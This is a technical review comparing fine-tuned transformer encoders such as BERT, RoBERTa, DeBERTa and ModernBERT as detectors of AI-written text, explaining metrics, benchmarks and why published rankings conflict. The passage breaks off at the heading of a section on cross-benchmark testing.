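# Comparing Fine-Tuned Transformer Classifiers as Detectors of AI-Written Text

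## How fine-tuned detectors work and how they are scored

AI-text detection means judging, from the text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote something. Universities want to use it on student essays. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) adds two other uses, detecting fake reviews and screening web pages that developers collect to train new models. Developers often build a detector from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) for other programs to use. To make a fine-tuned detector, they train the encoder further, or fine-tune it, on texts labelled "human" or "machine" until it gives a usable score for "machine-written".

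Researchers have compared many encoders as detectors, chiefly BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, but different studies rank them differently. The same detector can be nearly perfect on one dataset and close to chance on another. Many of these differences are easier to understand once one knows how a detector works and what the published scores measure.

### From a text to a verdict

A detector built on the base-sized BERT might be given a 150-word answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and have to classify it as human-written or AI-written. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described both the encoder and how to turn it into a classifier, and later detectors mostly follow that procedure.

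A tokenizer first cuts the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 30,000, and puts a special classification marker in front of them. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token and its position. Twelve transformer layers then revise these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. After the last layer, the detector keeps only the marker's vector, which serves as a summary of the whole text. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, so anything beyond that limit does not affect the verdict.

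A linear layer turns the summary vector $h$ into two numbers, $z_h$ for "human" and $z_m$ for "machine". It has two rows of 768 weights. These 1,536 weights are the only new part of the network, against some 110 million that come from BERT. A softmax function converts the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_h} + e^{z_m}}$$

If the sky answer gets $z_h = -1.2$ and $z_m = 2.0$, its score is 0.96. The calculation doesn't guarantee that 96 of every 100 texts with this score came from a machine, even though the score looks like a probability.

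The last step is the threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text machine-written. Many people use 0.5. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) instead tries a grid of thresholds on held-out validation texts and keeps the one with the best result for every later test. This gave 0.72 for a BERT detector and 0.76 for a RoBERTa one. A text that either detector scored at 0.6 would count as human under these thresholds but as machine-written under a threshold of 0.5.

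### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so as to lower the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training texts:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. The sky answer's score of 0.96 adds only 0.04 to the sum if a machine wrote it, but 3.2, about eighty times as much, if a person did. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the loss, and training adjusts all 110 million weights, not just those in the new layer, to reduce them.

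Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) describe a typical recipe in *Detecting the Machine*. They made one pass through the training texts in batches of 32, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and held out a tenth of the texts to select the best version of the network. On their larger dataset of 36,968 training texts, this comes to roughly a thousand weight updates. They used this recipe for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters). DeBERTa-v3's gradients became too small for low-precision arithmetic, so they trained it in full 32-bit precision. They also used batches of 16 for it and kept the final weights instead of selecting the best version. Detectors compared under a common protocol may therefore differ in more than their encoder.

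Scores also depend on chance, because the new layer starts from random weights and the training texts arrive in random order. Devlin and colleagues found the large BERT sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times and kept the best run. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, reported the median of ten runs for the same reason. Detection datasets are usually bigger than the ones that caused these problems, but a half-point lead between two encoders run once each is still weak evidence that one is better.

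A more serious problem is that the loss rewards any regularity that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to machine writing. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, collected human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. In English, the human answers averaged 143 words and ChatGPT's 198; for medical questions, the averages were 93 and 210. A detector could do well on this corpus by measuring length. Baidya and colleagues therefore matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count before training. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, point to repeated line breaks and bullet points as another such giveaway.

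### How the encoders differ

Fine-tuning starts with an encoder that has already been pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. BERT's main pretraining task is to fill in blanks. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. A second task is to tell whether one passage follows another in the source text.

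Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but concluded that BERT was undertrained. They trained on 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, used larger batches, chose new tokens to mask each time a sentence was repeated, dropped next-sentence prediction, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 tokens.

ELECTRA changes the pretraining task. A small helper network fills the blanks with plausible words, so that "the river flooded the valley" might become "the river crossed the valley". The main network then labels every token as original or replaced. If the helper produces the original word, the token counts as original. Clark and colleagues argue that this is more efficient because the network learns from every token, not only the hidden 15%. They discard the helper after pretraining.

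DeBERTa changes the attention mechanism. BERT adds a token's meaning and its position together in one vector, whereas He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, used separate vectors for content and relative position. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is then a sum of three products:

$$A_{ij} = Q^c_i \cdot K^c_j \;+\; Q^c_i \cdot K^r_{\delta(i,j)} \;+\; K^c_j \cdot Q^r_{\delta(j,i)}$$

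$Q$ and $K$ are learned transformations of the vectors, $c$ stands for content, $r$ for relative position, and $\delta$ for the distance between the tokens. The first product depends on the two words alone. The other two depend on a word and a distance, so "deep" and "learning" can affect each other more strongly side by side than in separate sentences. A fourth product, position with position, is possible, but the designers left it out because it adds little. (Baidya and colleagues describe all four as in use, which is a slip.)

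*DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) combined this attention mechanism with ELECTRA's replaced-token task. The change of task alone raised accuracy by 2.5 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At base size, BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 all have about 86 million parameters in their layers. DeBERTa-v3 is bigger overall because of its larger vocabulary table, which holds another 98 million parameters (128,000 entries of 768 numbers each).

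ModernBERT returns to filling in blanks as its pretraining task. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on far more text than its predecessors, 2 trillion tokens, and extended the input to 8,192 tokens. To reduce the computation that long inputs require, only every third layer lets each token attend to the whole text, and the other layers use a window of 128 tokens. ModernBERT is faster than the original BERT when texts vary in length, because it wastes no computation on the padding that makes short texts as long as the longest in their batch. When every text filled exactly 512 tokens, it was slower, processing about 148,000 tokens a second on a consumer graphics card, compared with about 180,000 for BERT. The speeds below are for texts of varying length and come from Warner and colleagues, who did not time ELECTRA.

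| Encoder, base size | Parameters | Vocabulary | Pretraining task | Longest input | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 110 million | 30,000 | hidden words, passage order | 512 | 90,000 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 125 million | 50,000 | hidden words | 512 | 90,000 |
| ELECTRA (2020) | 110 million | 30,000 | replaced words | 512 | – |
| DeBERTa-v3 (2021) | 184 million | 128,000 | replaced words | 512 | 35,000 |
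| ModernBERT (2024) | 149 million | 50,000 | hidden words | 8,192 | 147,000 |

The most specific suggestion for why pretraining might matter for detection concerns ELECTRA's replaced-token task, in which the encoder learns to pick out words that a language model inserted. This is practice at something like detection, and Wang and colleagues offer it as the reason ELECTRA often did best on unfamiliar topics in their tests, although RoBERTa did better on unfamiliar generators. The hypothesis is plausible, but the analogy is loose because ELECTRA's pretraining involves single replaced words inside human sentences, while a detector has to judge whole passages written by a machine.

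Longer inputs give a detector more evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained a detector based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on shortened scientific abstracts. Accuracy fell from 98.9% with the first 1,000 characters to 94.5% with the first 125. This experiment did not test inputs longer than 512 tokens, where ModernBERT's longer input limit would begin to matter.

When one released encoder beats another, the cause is unclear because they differ in design, pretraining task, training text and vocabulary all at once. Warner and colleagues reported ModernBERT slightly ahead of DeBERTa-v3 at base size on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests (88.4 against 88.1). *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) describes a controlled test in which both designs were pretrained on the same French data. The older DeBERTa-v3 design scored higher overall, and ModernBERT's main advantage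 was speed. Neither study is about detection, but the same problem affects comparisons of fine-tuned detectors, which rank particular released encoders. Ranking the ideas behind those encoders requires controlled pretraining, which is much more expensive.

### Zero-shot and dedicated detectors

A zero-shot detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, uses the word probabilities of an existing language model instead of being trained on labelled texts. Machine text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human text, but predictability alone is a poor guide. As Thorat and Caines explain, a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist produces unlikely word combinations whoever writes them. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio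 suggests machine text. Users still have to choose a threshold, which usually requires some labelled examples.

Dedicated detectors are systems built specifically to detect AI-written text. Some are open, such as RADAR, and others are commercial, such as Pangram. They may well contain a fine-tuned language model, but they differ from other detectors mostly in the effort that goes into their training data. Pangram's makers, for instance, look for texts that confuse their detector and retrain it on those. An early example, now of historical interest, is the classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise the output of its GPT-2 model.

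### What the scores mean

Suppose a detector has scored 100 human and 100 machine texts, with these invented results:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 18 | 6 |
| below 0.20 | 70 | 4 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 90 of the 100 machine texts, so its true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 90%. It wrongly flags 12 of the 100 human texts, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 12%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly, here 178 of 200, or 89%.

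Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts and the share of human texts labelled correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})\big)$$

In the example it is also 89% because the two groups are the same size, but test sets are often unbalanced. The English test set in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* has 66,183 machine-written texts and 12,583 human-written ones. A program that labeled every text there as machine-written would have 84% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

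Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. In the example, precision is 90 out of 102, or 88%, and F1 is 0.89. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The table gives 10,000 pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text scores higher in about 9,440 of them, counting pairs in the same row as half, so AUROC is 0.94. A detector with a high AUROC can still give useless verdicts at a given threshold. If all 200 scores were compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1 without changing their order, AUROC would stay the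 same, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every human text and accuracy would fall to 50%.

TPR at 1% FPR is the measure closest to what a school or a publisher might care about. It is the share of machine texts the detector catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of the human texts are flagged. In the example, the threshold has to rise to 0.95, and the detector then catches 60% of the machine texts, well below the 89% accuracy and the 0.94 AUROC. With only 100 human texts, the threshold depends on a single text; in the larger test set of Baidya and colleagues, with about 4,600 human texts, it would depend on 46. The measure also relies on whoever runs the detector being able to set the threshold on human texts like those in the test, which is easy for a researcher but may be impossible for a teacher.

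Thorat and Caines looked at the main metric in 20 detection papers and found little consistency, so two papers that both report "95" may describe quite different performance.

### The benchmarks

Most of the comparisons draw on a handful of public collections of human and machine text.

- HC3, the corpus of Guo and colleagues, has nearly 40,000 questions in English and Chinese with human answers and answers from the first public preview of ChatGPT, which dates from late 2022.
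- *HC3 Plus* (2023) adds translations, summaries and paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model; *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) calls these much harder to detect, because the machine version keeps the full content of a human source.
- M4, from Wang and colleagues, has about 148,000 texts in seven languages, with machine texts from six models of 2022 and 2023, among them ChatGPT, GPT-4 and BLOOMz.
- *MAGE* (2023) covers seven kinds of writing and 27 models, none later than 2023.
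- RAID, which Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built to be difficult, has over 6 million machine texts from 11 models no later than early 2024, with 11 kinds of deliberate alteration meant to fool detectors.

By the end of 2026, all of these generating models are more than two years old. A score on any of the five collections measures how well a detector recognises text from before mid-2024.

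## Architectures trained and tested on the same dataset

The simplest way to compare encoders is to fine-tune each one on the same dataset and test it on texts held out from that dataset. These in-distribution tests usually give near-perfect scores, but the published rankings conflict. RoBERTa comes first in one comparison and last in two others, while DeBERTa's results are roughly the reverse. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how each team trained its detectors. Some of the datasets are also so easy that much simpler programs do as well as any encoder.

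### Five encoders on HC3 and ELI5

Baidya and colleagues built two datasets of answers to questions. For the first, they took HC3, kept one human and one ChatGPT answer per question and removed repeated questions, which cut 47,734 pairs to 23,363. For the second, ELI5, they took 15,000 questions and human answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and had Mistral-7B, a small open language model from 2023, answer the same questions. Since 69% of the HC3 pairs come from the same forum, the datasets probably differ more in which model wrote the machine answers than in style, though Baidya and colleagues describe HC3 as formal and ELI5 as conversational.

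Matching human and machine answers by length removed only about 1% of the HC3 texts and 5% of the ELI5 texts. The HC3 figure is surprisingly low, because ChatGPT's English answers are almost 40% longer than the human ones on average, according to Guo and colleagues. Baidya and colleagues don't report word counts after matching, so length may still help a detector somewhat. They also capped Mistral's ELI5 answers at 150 tokens, and answers that hit the cap stop mid-sentence, which could be another clue for a detector.

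They trained each encoder for a single pass, then tested it on a held-out fifth of the texts (9,242 for HC3 and 5,716 for ELI5). The last two rows of the table show simpler detectors that they trained on the same texts.

| Detector | HC3 AUROC | HC3 accuracy | ELI5 AUROC | ELI5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 96.8% | 0.9998 | 96.5% |
| ELECTRA | 0.9972 | 86.4% | 0.9975 | 96.1% |
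| DistilBERT | 0.9968 | 95.0% | 0.9983 | 96.9% |
| BERT | 0.9947 | 90.4% | 0.9943 | 93.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9913 | 88.9% | 0.9530 | 77.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0.9995 | 99.2% | 0.9982 | 97.5% |
| XGBoost on text features | 0.9996 | 99.3% | 0.9971 | 97.3% |

RoBERTa has the highest AUROC of the encoders on both datasets. Its scores mean that, out of 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text, it ranks 6 in the wrong order on HC3 and 2 on ELI5. BERT gets 53 and 57 wrong, and DeBERTa 87 and 470. The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of at least 0.994 for fine-tuned encoders, but DeBERTa scores below that on both datasets.

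Ranking the detectors by accuracy gives a different order than ranking them by AUROC. On HC3, for example, ELECTRA is second by AUROC but last by accuracy. Nearly all of the errors must be human answers flagged as AI-written, because every encoder gave the machine texts an average score above 0.998, so hardly any of those texts can have scored below a threshold of 0.5. By this estimate, BERT flagged about 19% of the human answers on HC3, ELECTRA flagged 27% on HC3, and DeBERTa flagged 44% on ELI5. RoBERTa flagged 6% to 7%. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms, because the detectors still score most human texts below most machine texts.

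The cross-entropy losses suggest that some of the training runs went badly. A classifier that scores every text 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. On held-out HC3 texts, ELECTRA's loss was 0.87 and DeBERTa's was 0.98, and on ELI5 DeBERTa's was 1.24. By the measure that training is supposed to improve, these detectors did worse than a constant guess, even on texts from the dataset they were trained on. RoBERTa's loss was about 0.22 on both datasets, and XGBoost's on HC3 was 0.02. Baidya and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. It may mean that the training recipe suited some encoders much better than others, in which case the rankings in the table reflect how well each training run went as much as the quality of the encoders.

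### Simpler detectors on the same texts

The convolutional network has fewer than 5 million parameters and no pretraining. It turns each word into 128 numbers and slides 512 learned filters along the text, 128 for each window length from two to five words. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter and computes the score from those 512 values. Such a network can detect short phrases, but not where they occur in the text or how they relate to each other.

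XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Baidya and colleagues gave it more than 60 measurements of each text, such as readability, punctuation, the mix of nouns and verbs, and the density of stock phrases like "it is worth noting". One of the most useful was how much a text's predictability, as measured by GPT-2, varies from sentence to sentence, because it varies more in human writing.

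Both of these detectors were more accurate than every encoder on both datasets, and on HC3 they also had a slightly higher AUROC than RoBERTa. A random forest (another method based on decision trees) using only 22 simple measurements, such as sentence length, comma density and the share of contractions, reached an AUROC of 0.977 on HC3 and 0.962 on ELI5, where it scored higher than DeBERTa.

Baidya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuned encoders "dominate all other families". Their in-distribution results don't support this, although most of the encoders do hold up better on the other dataset. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the convolutional network could train for up to ten epochs and the encoders trained for one. Still, if phrases of two to five words are enough to separate the two labels, the test can show almost nothing about what a pretrained encoder adds.

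### Comparisons that favour ModernBERT and DeBERTa

In *Mixture of Detectors*, Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025) used newer generators. Their dataset has 80,000 texts, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The texts are Reddit posts, news, Wikipedia passages, scientific abstracts and answers to questions. They trained base-sized encoders on 70% of the texts and kept 10% for testing. The XGBoost detector in the last row used only word counts, weighted to favor rare words.

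| Detector | Accuracy | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.45% | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| DistilBERT | 99.25% | 1.25% | 0.26% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.37% | 3.22% | 0.03% |
| BERT | 98.03% | 3.82% | 0.11% |
| RoBERTa | 97.05% | 5.84% | 0.06% |
| XGBoost on word counts | 98.33% | 1.36% | 1.97% |

This test is also near its ceiling, since a classifier using only word counts beat BERT and RoBERTa. ModernBERT correctly classified only about 16 more of the 8,000 test texts than DistilBERT did. RoBERTa came last because it labeled too much human text as machine-written. It missed almost no machine text, so a higher threshold might have improved its rank. Lekkala and colleagues do not report AUROC for these detectors, so we cannot tell how much the ranking would change with better thresholds.

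DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT and slightly worse at understanding language, yet it was more accurate than BERT here and on both of Baidya and colleagues' datasets. Accuracy on these tests therefore depends on more than how well a model understands English.

The encoders' scores differed slightly more on harder tasks. When Lekkala and colleagues also had the encoders identify the generator, ModernBERT reached 94.6% accuracy, while four others scored between 91.8% and 92.7%. DeBERTa was best at finding where authorship changes within a mixed text, with 98.8% to ModernBERT's 98.7%, and DistilBERT was last with 97.5%. The ranking depends on the task even within one paper.

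Several of the paper's other figures should be read with care. Lekkala and colleagues made five altered copies of every human and machine text, using synonyms, misspellings, look-alike letters, swapped capitals and invisible spaces, and then trained detectors on the enlarged set. In their tables, BERT has the highest accuracy on altered texts, at 94.46%, but in their discussion they credit ModernBERT, which scored 94.23%. They also report an F1 of 98.22% for ModernBERT on human texts. This is impossible because the model recognised only 93.69% of them, which limits its F1 to 96.7% even with perfect precision.

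The paper reports 96.4% accuracy for the best version of the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT and 72.2% for Binoculars, another zero-shot detector. These figures fit the detectors' error rates only if about four-fifths of the test texts were machine-written. The encoders' dataset was half and half, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy is 94.8% for Fast-DetectGPT and 78.9% for Binoculars. ModernBERT is still ahead of both, though its lead over Fast-DetectGPT is somewhat larger than the paper reports and its lead over Binoculars is smaller.

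The strongest result for DeBERTa comes from *DeBERTa-ConPara*, which describes a detector trained on 1.55 million texts, mostly from HC3 Plus, M4, MAGE and RAID. The researchers fine-tuned the large versions of DeBERTa-v3, BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, with the same settings and random seed. They then submitted all three to RAID's hidden test, which makes up a tenth of the benchmark and has unpublished labels.

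| Encoder, large size | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.996 | 96.6% |
| BERT | 0.991 | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa | 0.943 | 71.2% |

This test separates the encoders much more clearly than the earlier ones, partly because RAID is harder and partly because TPR at 1% FPR is a stricter measure than accuracy. But the results are unstable. RoBERTa scored nine points above BERT on the team's own validation texts but nineteen points below it on the hidden test. Retraining one version of the detector with three different seeds produced scores that spanned almost 11 points, so DeBERTa's six-point lead over BERT could be luck, though its 25-point lead over RoBERTa is less likely to be.

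### What differs besides the encoder

The three comparisons differ in so many ways that their rankings can't be put down to architecture.

| | Baidya and colleagues | Lekkala and colleagues | *DeBERTa-ConPara* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 36,968 and 22,862 | 56,000 | 1,549,358 |
| Encoder size | base | base | large |
| Passes through the texts | 1 | 3 (given for altered texts) | 5 (given for the size comparison) |
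| RoBERTa's place | first of five | last of five | last of three |
| DeBERTa's place | last of five | third of five | first of three |

DeBERTa ranks higher as training gets longer. This could be a coincidence, since the datasets also differ, but Baidya and colleagues' training setup makes undertraining a plausible explanation for DeBERTa's poor results there. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Baidya and colleagues set the warm-up to 6% of the run for four of the encoders but fixed it at 500 updates for DeBERTa. A single pass through ELI5 takes only about 1,290 updates in batches of 16, so DeBERTa spent nearly 40% of that run warming up. On HC3 the share was about 24%. Five passes through the *DeBERTa-ConPara* corpus, by contrast, take roughly 240,000 updates.

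The accuracies fit this reading. RoBERTa-base scored between 96% and 98% on all three datasets. DeBERTa-v3-base scored 88.9% and 77.9% on the two datasets from Baidya and colleagues, and 98.4% on the one from Lekkala and colleagues. RoBERTa fell from first to last mainly because the other encoders scored higher on the Lekkala dataset.

Software faults can matter even more. Besides the precision problem with DeBERTa, Baidya and colleagues found that saving and reloading the detector reset all 24 of its normalisation layers to random values, because the layer names no longer matched. The AUROC dropped to about 0.50, which is chance level. They noticed the fault and stopped saving intermediate versions. If they had missed it, they might have published a near-chance score for DeBERTa and blamed its attention mechanism.

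Teams also differ in how they choose which weights to keep. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* team kept the version with the best balanced accuracy on validation texts. Baidya and colleagues contradict themselves. In their methods section, they describe choosing the best version by AUROC for every encoder except DeBERTa, but in their appendix they state that they used the weights from the end of training for all five. If the appendix is right, an encoder that got worse late in training would have been tested with those worse weights.

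*DeBERTa-ConPara* measures the effect of model size by comparing the base and large versions of DeBERTa-v3 with the same data, settings and seed. Moving from base to large raised balanced accuracy from 94.6% to 96.6% and AUROC from 0.987 to 0.993. The two-point gain in balanced accuracy is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in Lekkala and colleagues' table, so comparing a large encoder from one family with a base encoder from another shows little about how the families differ.

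Comparisons that use identical settings can also be unfair, because a setting that suits one encoder may not suit another. *DeBERTa-ConPara* used a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for all three large encoders. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used that rate for the base-sized RoBERTa but halved it for the large one. RoBERTa may have come last on RAID partly because its learning rate was too high, though nobody has tested this.

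Some developers also freeze part of the encoder, leaving its pretrained weights unchanged, and train only the upper layers or the new output layer. This takes less compute, but the resulting detector differs from one trained in every layer, even if both have the same name. Shen and colleagues trained every layer.

Ranking encoders reliably would require tuning the training recipe for each one, repeating every run with several seeds, and using a dataset too hard for a simple word-count classifier. None of these three comparisons meets all of those conditions, and none reports repeated runs for each encoder. The safest conclusion is that any of the common encoders, if properly trained, can do very well on texts like those it was trained on.

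### Handcrafted features added to an encoder

XGBoost does so well with measurements such as readability and punctuation that it is natural to combine them with an encoder. Mohamed Mady and three colleagues tried this twice in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

In May, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* computed 62 features for each text and kept the 30 most informative. A small network weighted these features separately for every text, and the detector joined the result to the encoder's summary vector before the final layers. The detector trained on HC3 Plus. On held-out questions and answers from that collection, the features raised BERT's balanced accuracy only from 98.3% to 98.8%. On M4, which was not used for training, they raised the average over five kinds of text from 79.6% to 81.9% and the score on scientific abstracts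 from 69.4% to 75.6%. The paper concluded that features substantially improve transfer to new data.

DeBERTa with features did slightly better still on M4, at 82.4%. The paper presents this combination as its best but gives no score for DeBERTa without the features, so the only evidence that the features helped comes from BERT.

By October, in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, the same researchers had dropped the features. They trained four pairs of large DeBERTa-v3 models, with one model in each pair using the features and the other not. The pairs differed in how the researchers cleaned unusual characters out of the texts. On RAID's hidden test, the features lowered the TPR at 1% FPR in every pair, by 0.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the drop was in poetry. In one pair, the detector caught 38% of machine-written poems with the features and 88% without them.

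They also switched off the features in a detector trained with them. On 20,000 texts like the training texts, AUROC stayed at 0.993, and a detector trained without features caught the same share of machine texts (92.3% at 1% FPR). Outside the training distribution, the features lowered TPR by 23 points on texts from SemEval-2024, a public detection contest, and by nearly 8 points on the translations, summaries and paraphrases in HC3 Plus.

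Differences in setup may explain why the two results disagree. The clear gain in May was for a small encoder trained on a single source. The October encoder was about three times as large and trained on ten times as many texts, so it may have already learned what the features could offer. The October design also used one number per text to let in or keep out all the features together, while the May design weighted them individually. The one exception to the harm was on M4GT-Bench, a successor to M4 from many of the same researchers, where the features raised the TPR by about three points. Both of the clear gains outside the training data therefore come from one family of benchmarks. Developers can't count on features to help, and should test a detector with and without them on several outside datasets before keeping them.

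### Plain RoBERTa against specialised detectors

New detection papers often introduce a benchmark together with a detector designed for it, and show that the detector beats older ones. Shen and colleagues object that many of these papers use OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text as the baseline without training it on the new benchmark, while the specialised detector has had some access to the benchmark's data. The comparison can't show whether the gain comes from the new design or just from the data.

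Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a plain RoBERTa on each benchmark's own training texts. They added one linear layer, trained for three epochs with a batch size of 32, and truncated every text to 512 tokens. They used the base or large version depending on the size of the competing model, and in one case they used both.

The effect of training data is clearest on MIRAGE, a benchmark of 188,000 test texts with 17 generators. Its makers trained their detector, DetectAnyLLM, on only 500 human texts and 500 versions polished by GPT-3.5. DetectAnyLLM reaches an AUROC of 0.934, while the 2019 classifier, a RoBERTa, reaches 0.510. When Shen and colleagues trained a fresh base-sized RoBERTa on the same 1,000 texts, it also reached 0.934, so the training data accounts for the whole gap in AUROC.

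| Benchmark | Specialised or rival detector | Measure | Rival | Plain RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs, GPT-4o reviews | Anchor | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 63.5% | 100.0% (base) |
| MAGE | Longformer | balanced accuracy | 90.5% | 89.2% (large) |
| FAID | FAID's own | accuracy, three classes | 95.6% | 93.7% (base) |
| MIRAGE | DetectAnyLLM | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 (base), 0.963 (large) |

The widest margin is on the IntelLabs benchmark, a set of peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences. Its makers designed their detector, Anchor, to keep false alarms very rare, since a false alarm could lead to a reviewer being wrongly accused. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand human reviews, RoBERTa caught nearly every review written by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, while Anchor caught about 60%. RoBERTa also did better on reviews from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which neither detector had used in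 training.

The comparison is uneven, though. Anchor relies on reference reviews generated by language models and uses the benchmark only to set a threshold for each model, whereas fine-tuning adjusted RoBERTa's 125 million weights to reviews like those in the test set. The result is good evidence that anyone with labelled reviews should train on them, but weaker evidence about which method would be better for someone without any.

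On MAGE, Shen and colleagues compare their 512-token RoBERTa with Longformer, an encoder that reads up to 4,096 tokens. The MAGE paper reports that Longformer was the strongest of the detectors tested and attributes this to its long input. Shen and colleagues describe RoBERTa as matching it, which is slightly generous. RoBERTa is 1.3 points behind in balanced accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.982 against 0.990, so it ranks almost twice as many pairs of human and AI texts in the wrong order. It does better than Longformer on paraphrased texts. The result does show that most of Longformer's performance doesn't depend on reading beyond the first 512 tokens. The short input still has a weakness that these scores don't measure, because someone could escape detection by opening with 512 tokens of human writing.

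They also call the result on FAID "essentially tied". FAID is a collection of student theses and paper abstracts labelled as human, machine or mixed. Its own detector adds a searchable database of examples to the encoder. Plain RoBERTa scores 1.9 points lower, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance because RoBERTa's score varied by only 0.1 points over three training runs. An older specialised system, LLM-DetectAIve, also did slightly better than RoBERTa, with 94.3%. FAID's design seems to help on its own data, but RoBERTa overtakes it on essays, which neither had trained on.

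The claim that plain RoBERTa "matches or exceeds" specialised detectors holds on two of the four benchmarks and narrowly fails on the other two, at least in distribution. Plain RoBERTa doesn't have to win everywhere to be the right baseline. If a new detector beats a plain encoder trained on the same texts by one or two points, only that improvement can be credited to its design, even if it beats the 2019 classifier by far more.

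Other teams' failed additions support the same view. Lekkala and colleagues tried a "mixture of experts", in which a detector sends each text to one of several small classifiers or blends their outputs. BERT's accuracy at naming the generator fell from 92.6% with a single classifier to 90.0% with six. The "ConPara" in *DeBERTa-ConPara* refers to extra training on paraphrases to make the detector robust to rewording. The full version of this training lowered the TPR on RAID at 5% FPR from 97.7% to 95.9%, and its developers left it out of the final detector.

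Shen and colleagues' results also show how much an in-distribution score depends on the benchmark, even when the encoder family and training recipe are nearly constant. At a 1% false-positive rate, plain RoBERTa detects 99.9% of machine texts on IntelLabs, 92.4% on FAID, 80.1% on MAGE and 78.4% on MIRAGE. The AUROCs for the same four tests all lie between 0.976 and 1.000. A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 0.98 and still miss a fifth of machine-written texts at that false-positive rate, even on the kind of text it trained on.

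## Detectors tested on text unlike their training data

In use, detectors have to classify text on topics, in genres and from language models that were not represented in their training data. Sometimes only the topic or only the generating model is new, but both usually change when researchers train a detector on one benchmark and test it on another.

Changing only the generator and changing only the topic tend to cause opposite errors. If only the generator is new, the human texts still resemble those in the training data, so at a fixed threshold the false-positive rate stays the same and the detector can only get worse by missing more machine texts. A new topic changes the human texts too, and the detector may start to flag them as machine-written.

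FAID, with its human, machine and mixed academic texts, allows a fairly clean comparison. Shen and colleagues tested the RoBERTa-base detector they had trained on it on four kinds of text:

| Test texts | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|
| Familiar topics, familiar generators | 93.7% |
| Familiar topics, new generators (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma) | 92.7% |
| New topic (English-exam essays), familiar generators | 72.7% |
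| New topic, new generators | 67.7% |

The new topic cost 21 points and the new generators cost one. Other studies, however, have found new generators that do far more damage.

### From one benchmark to another

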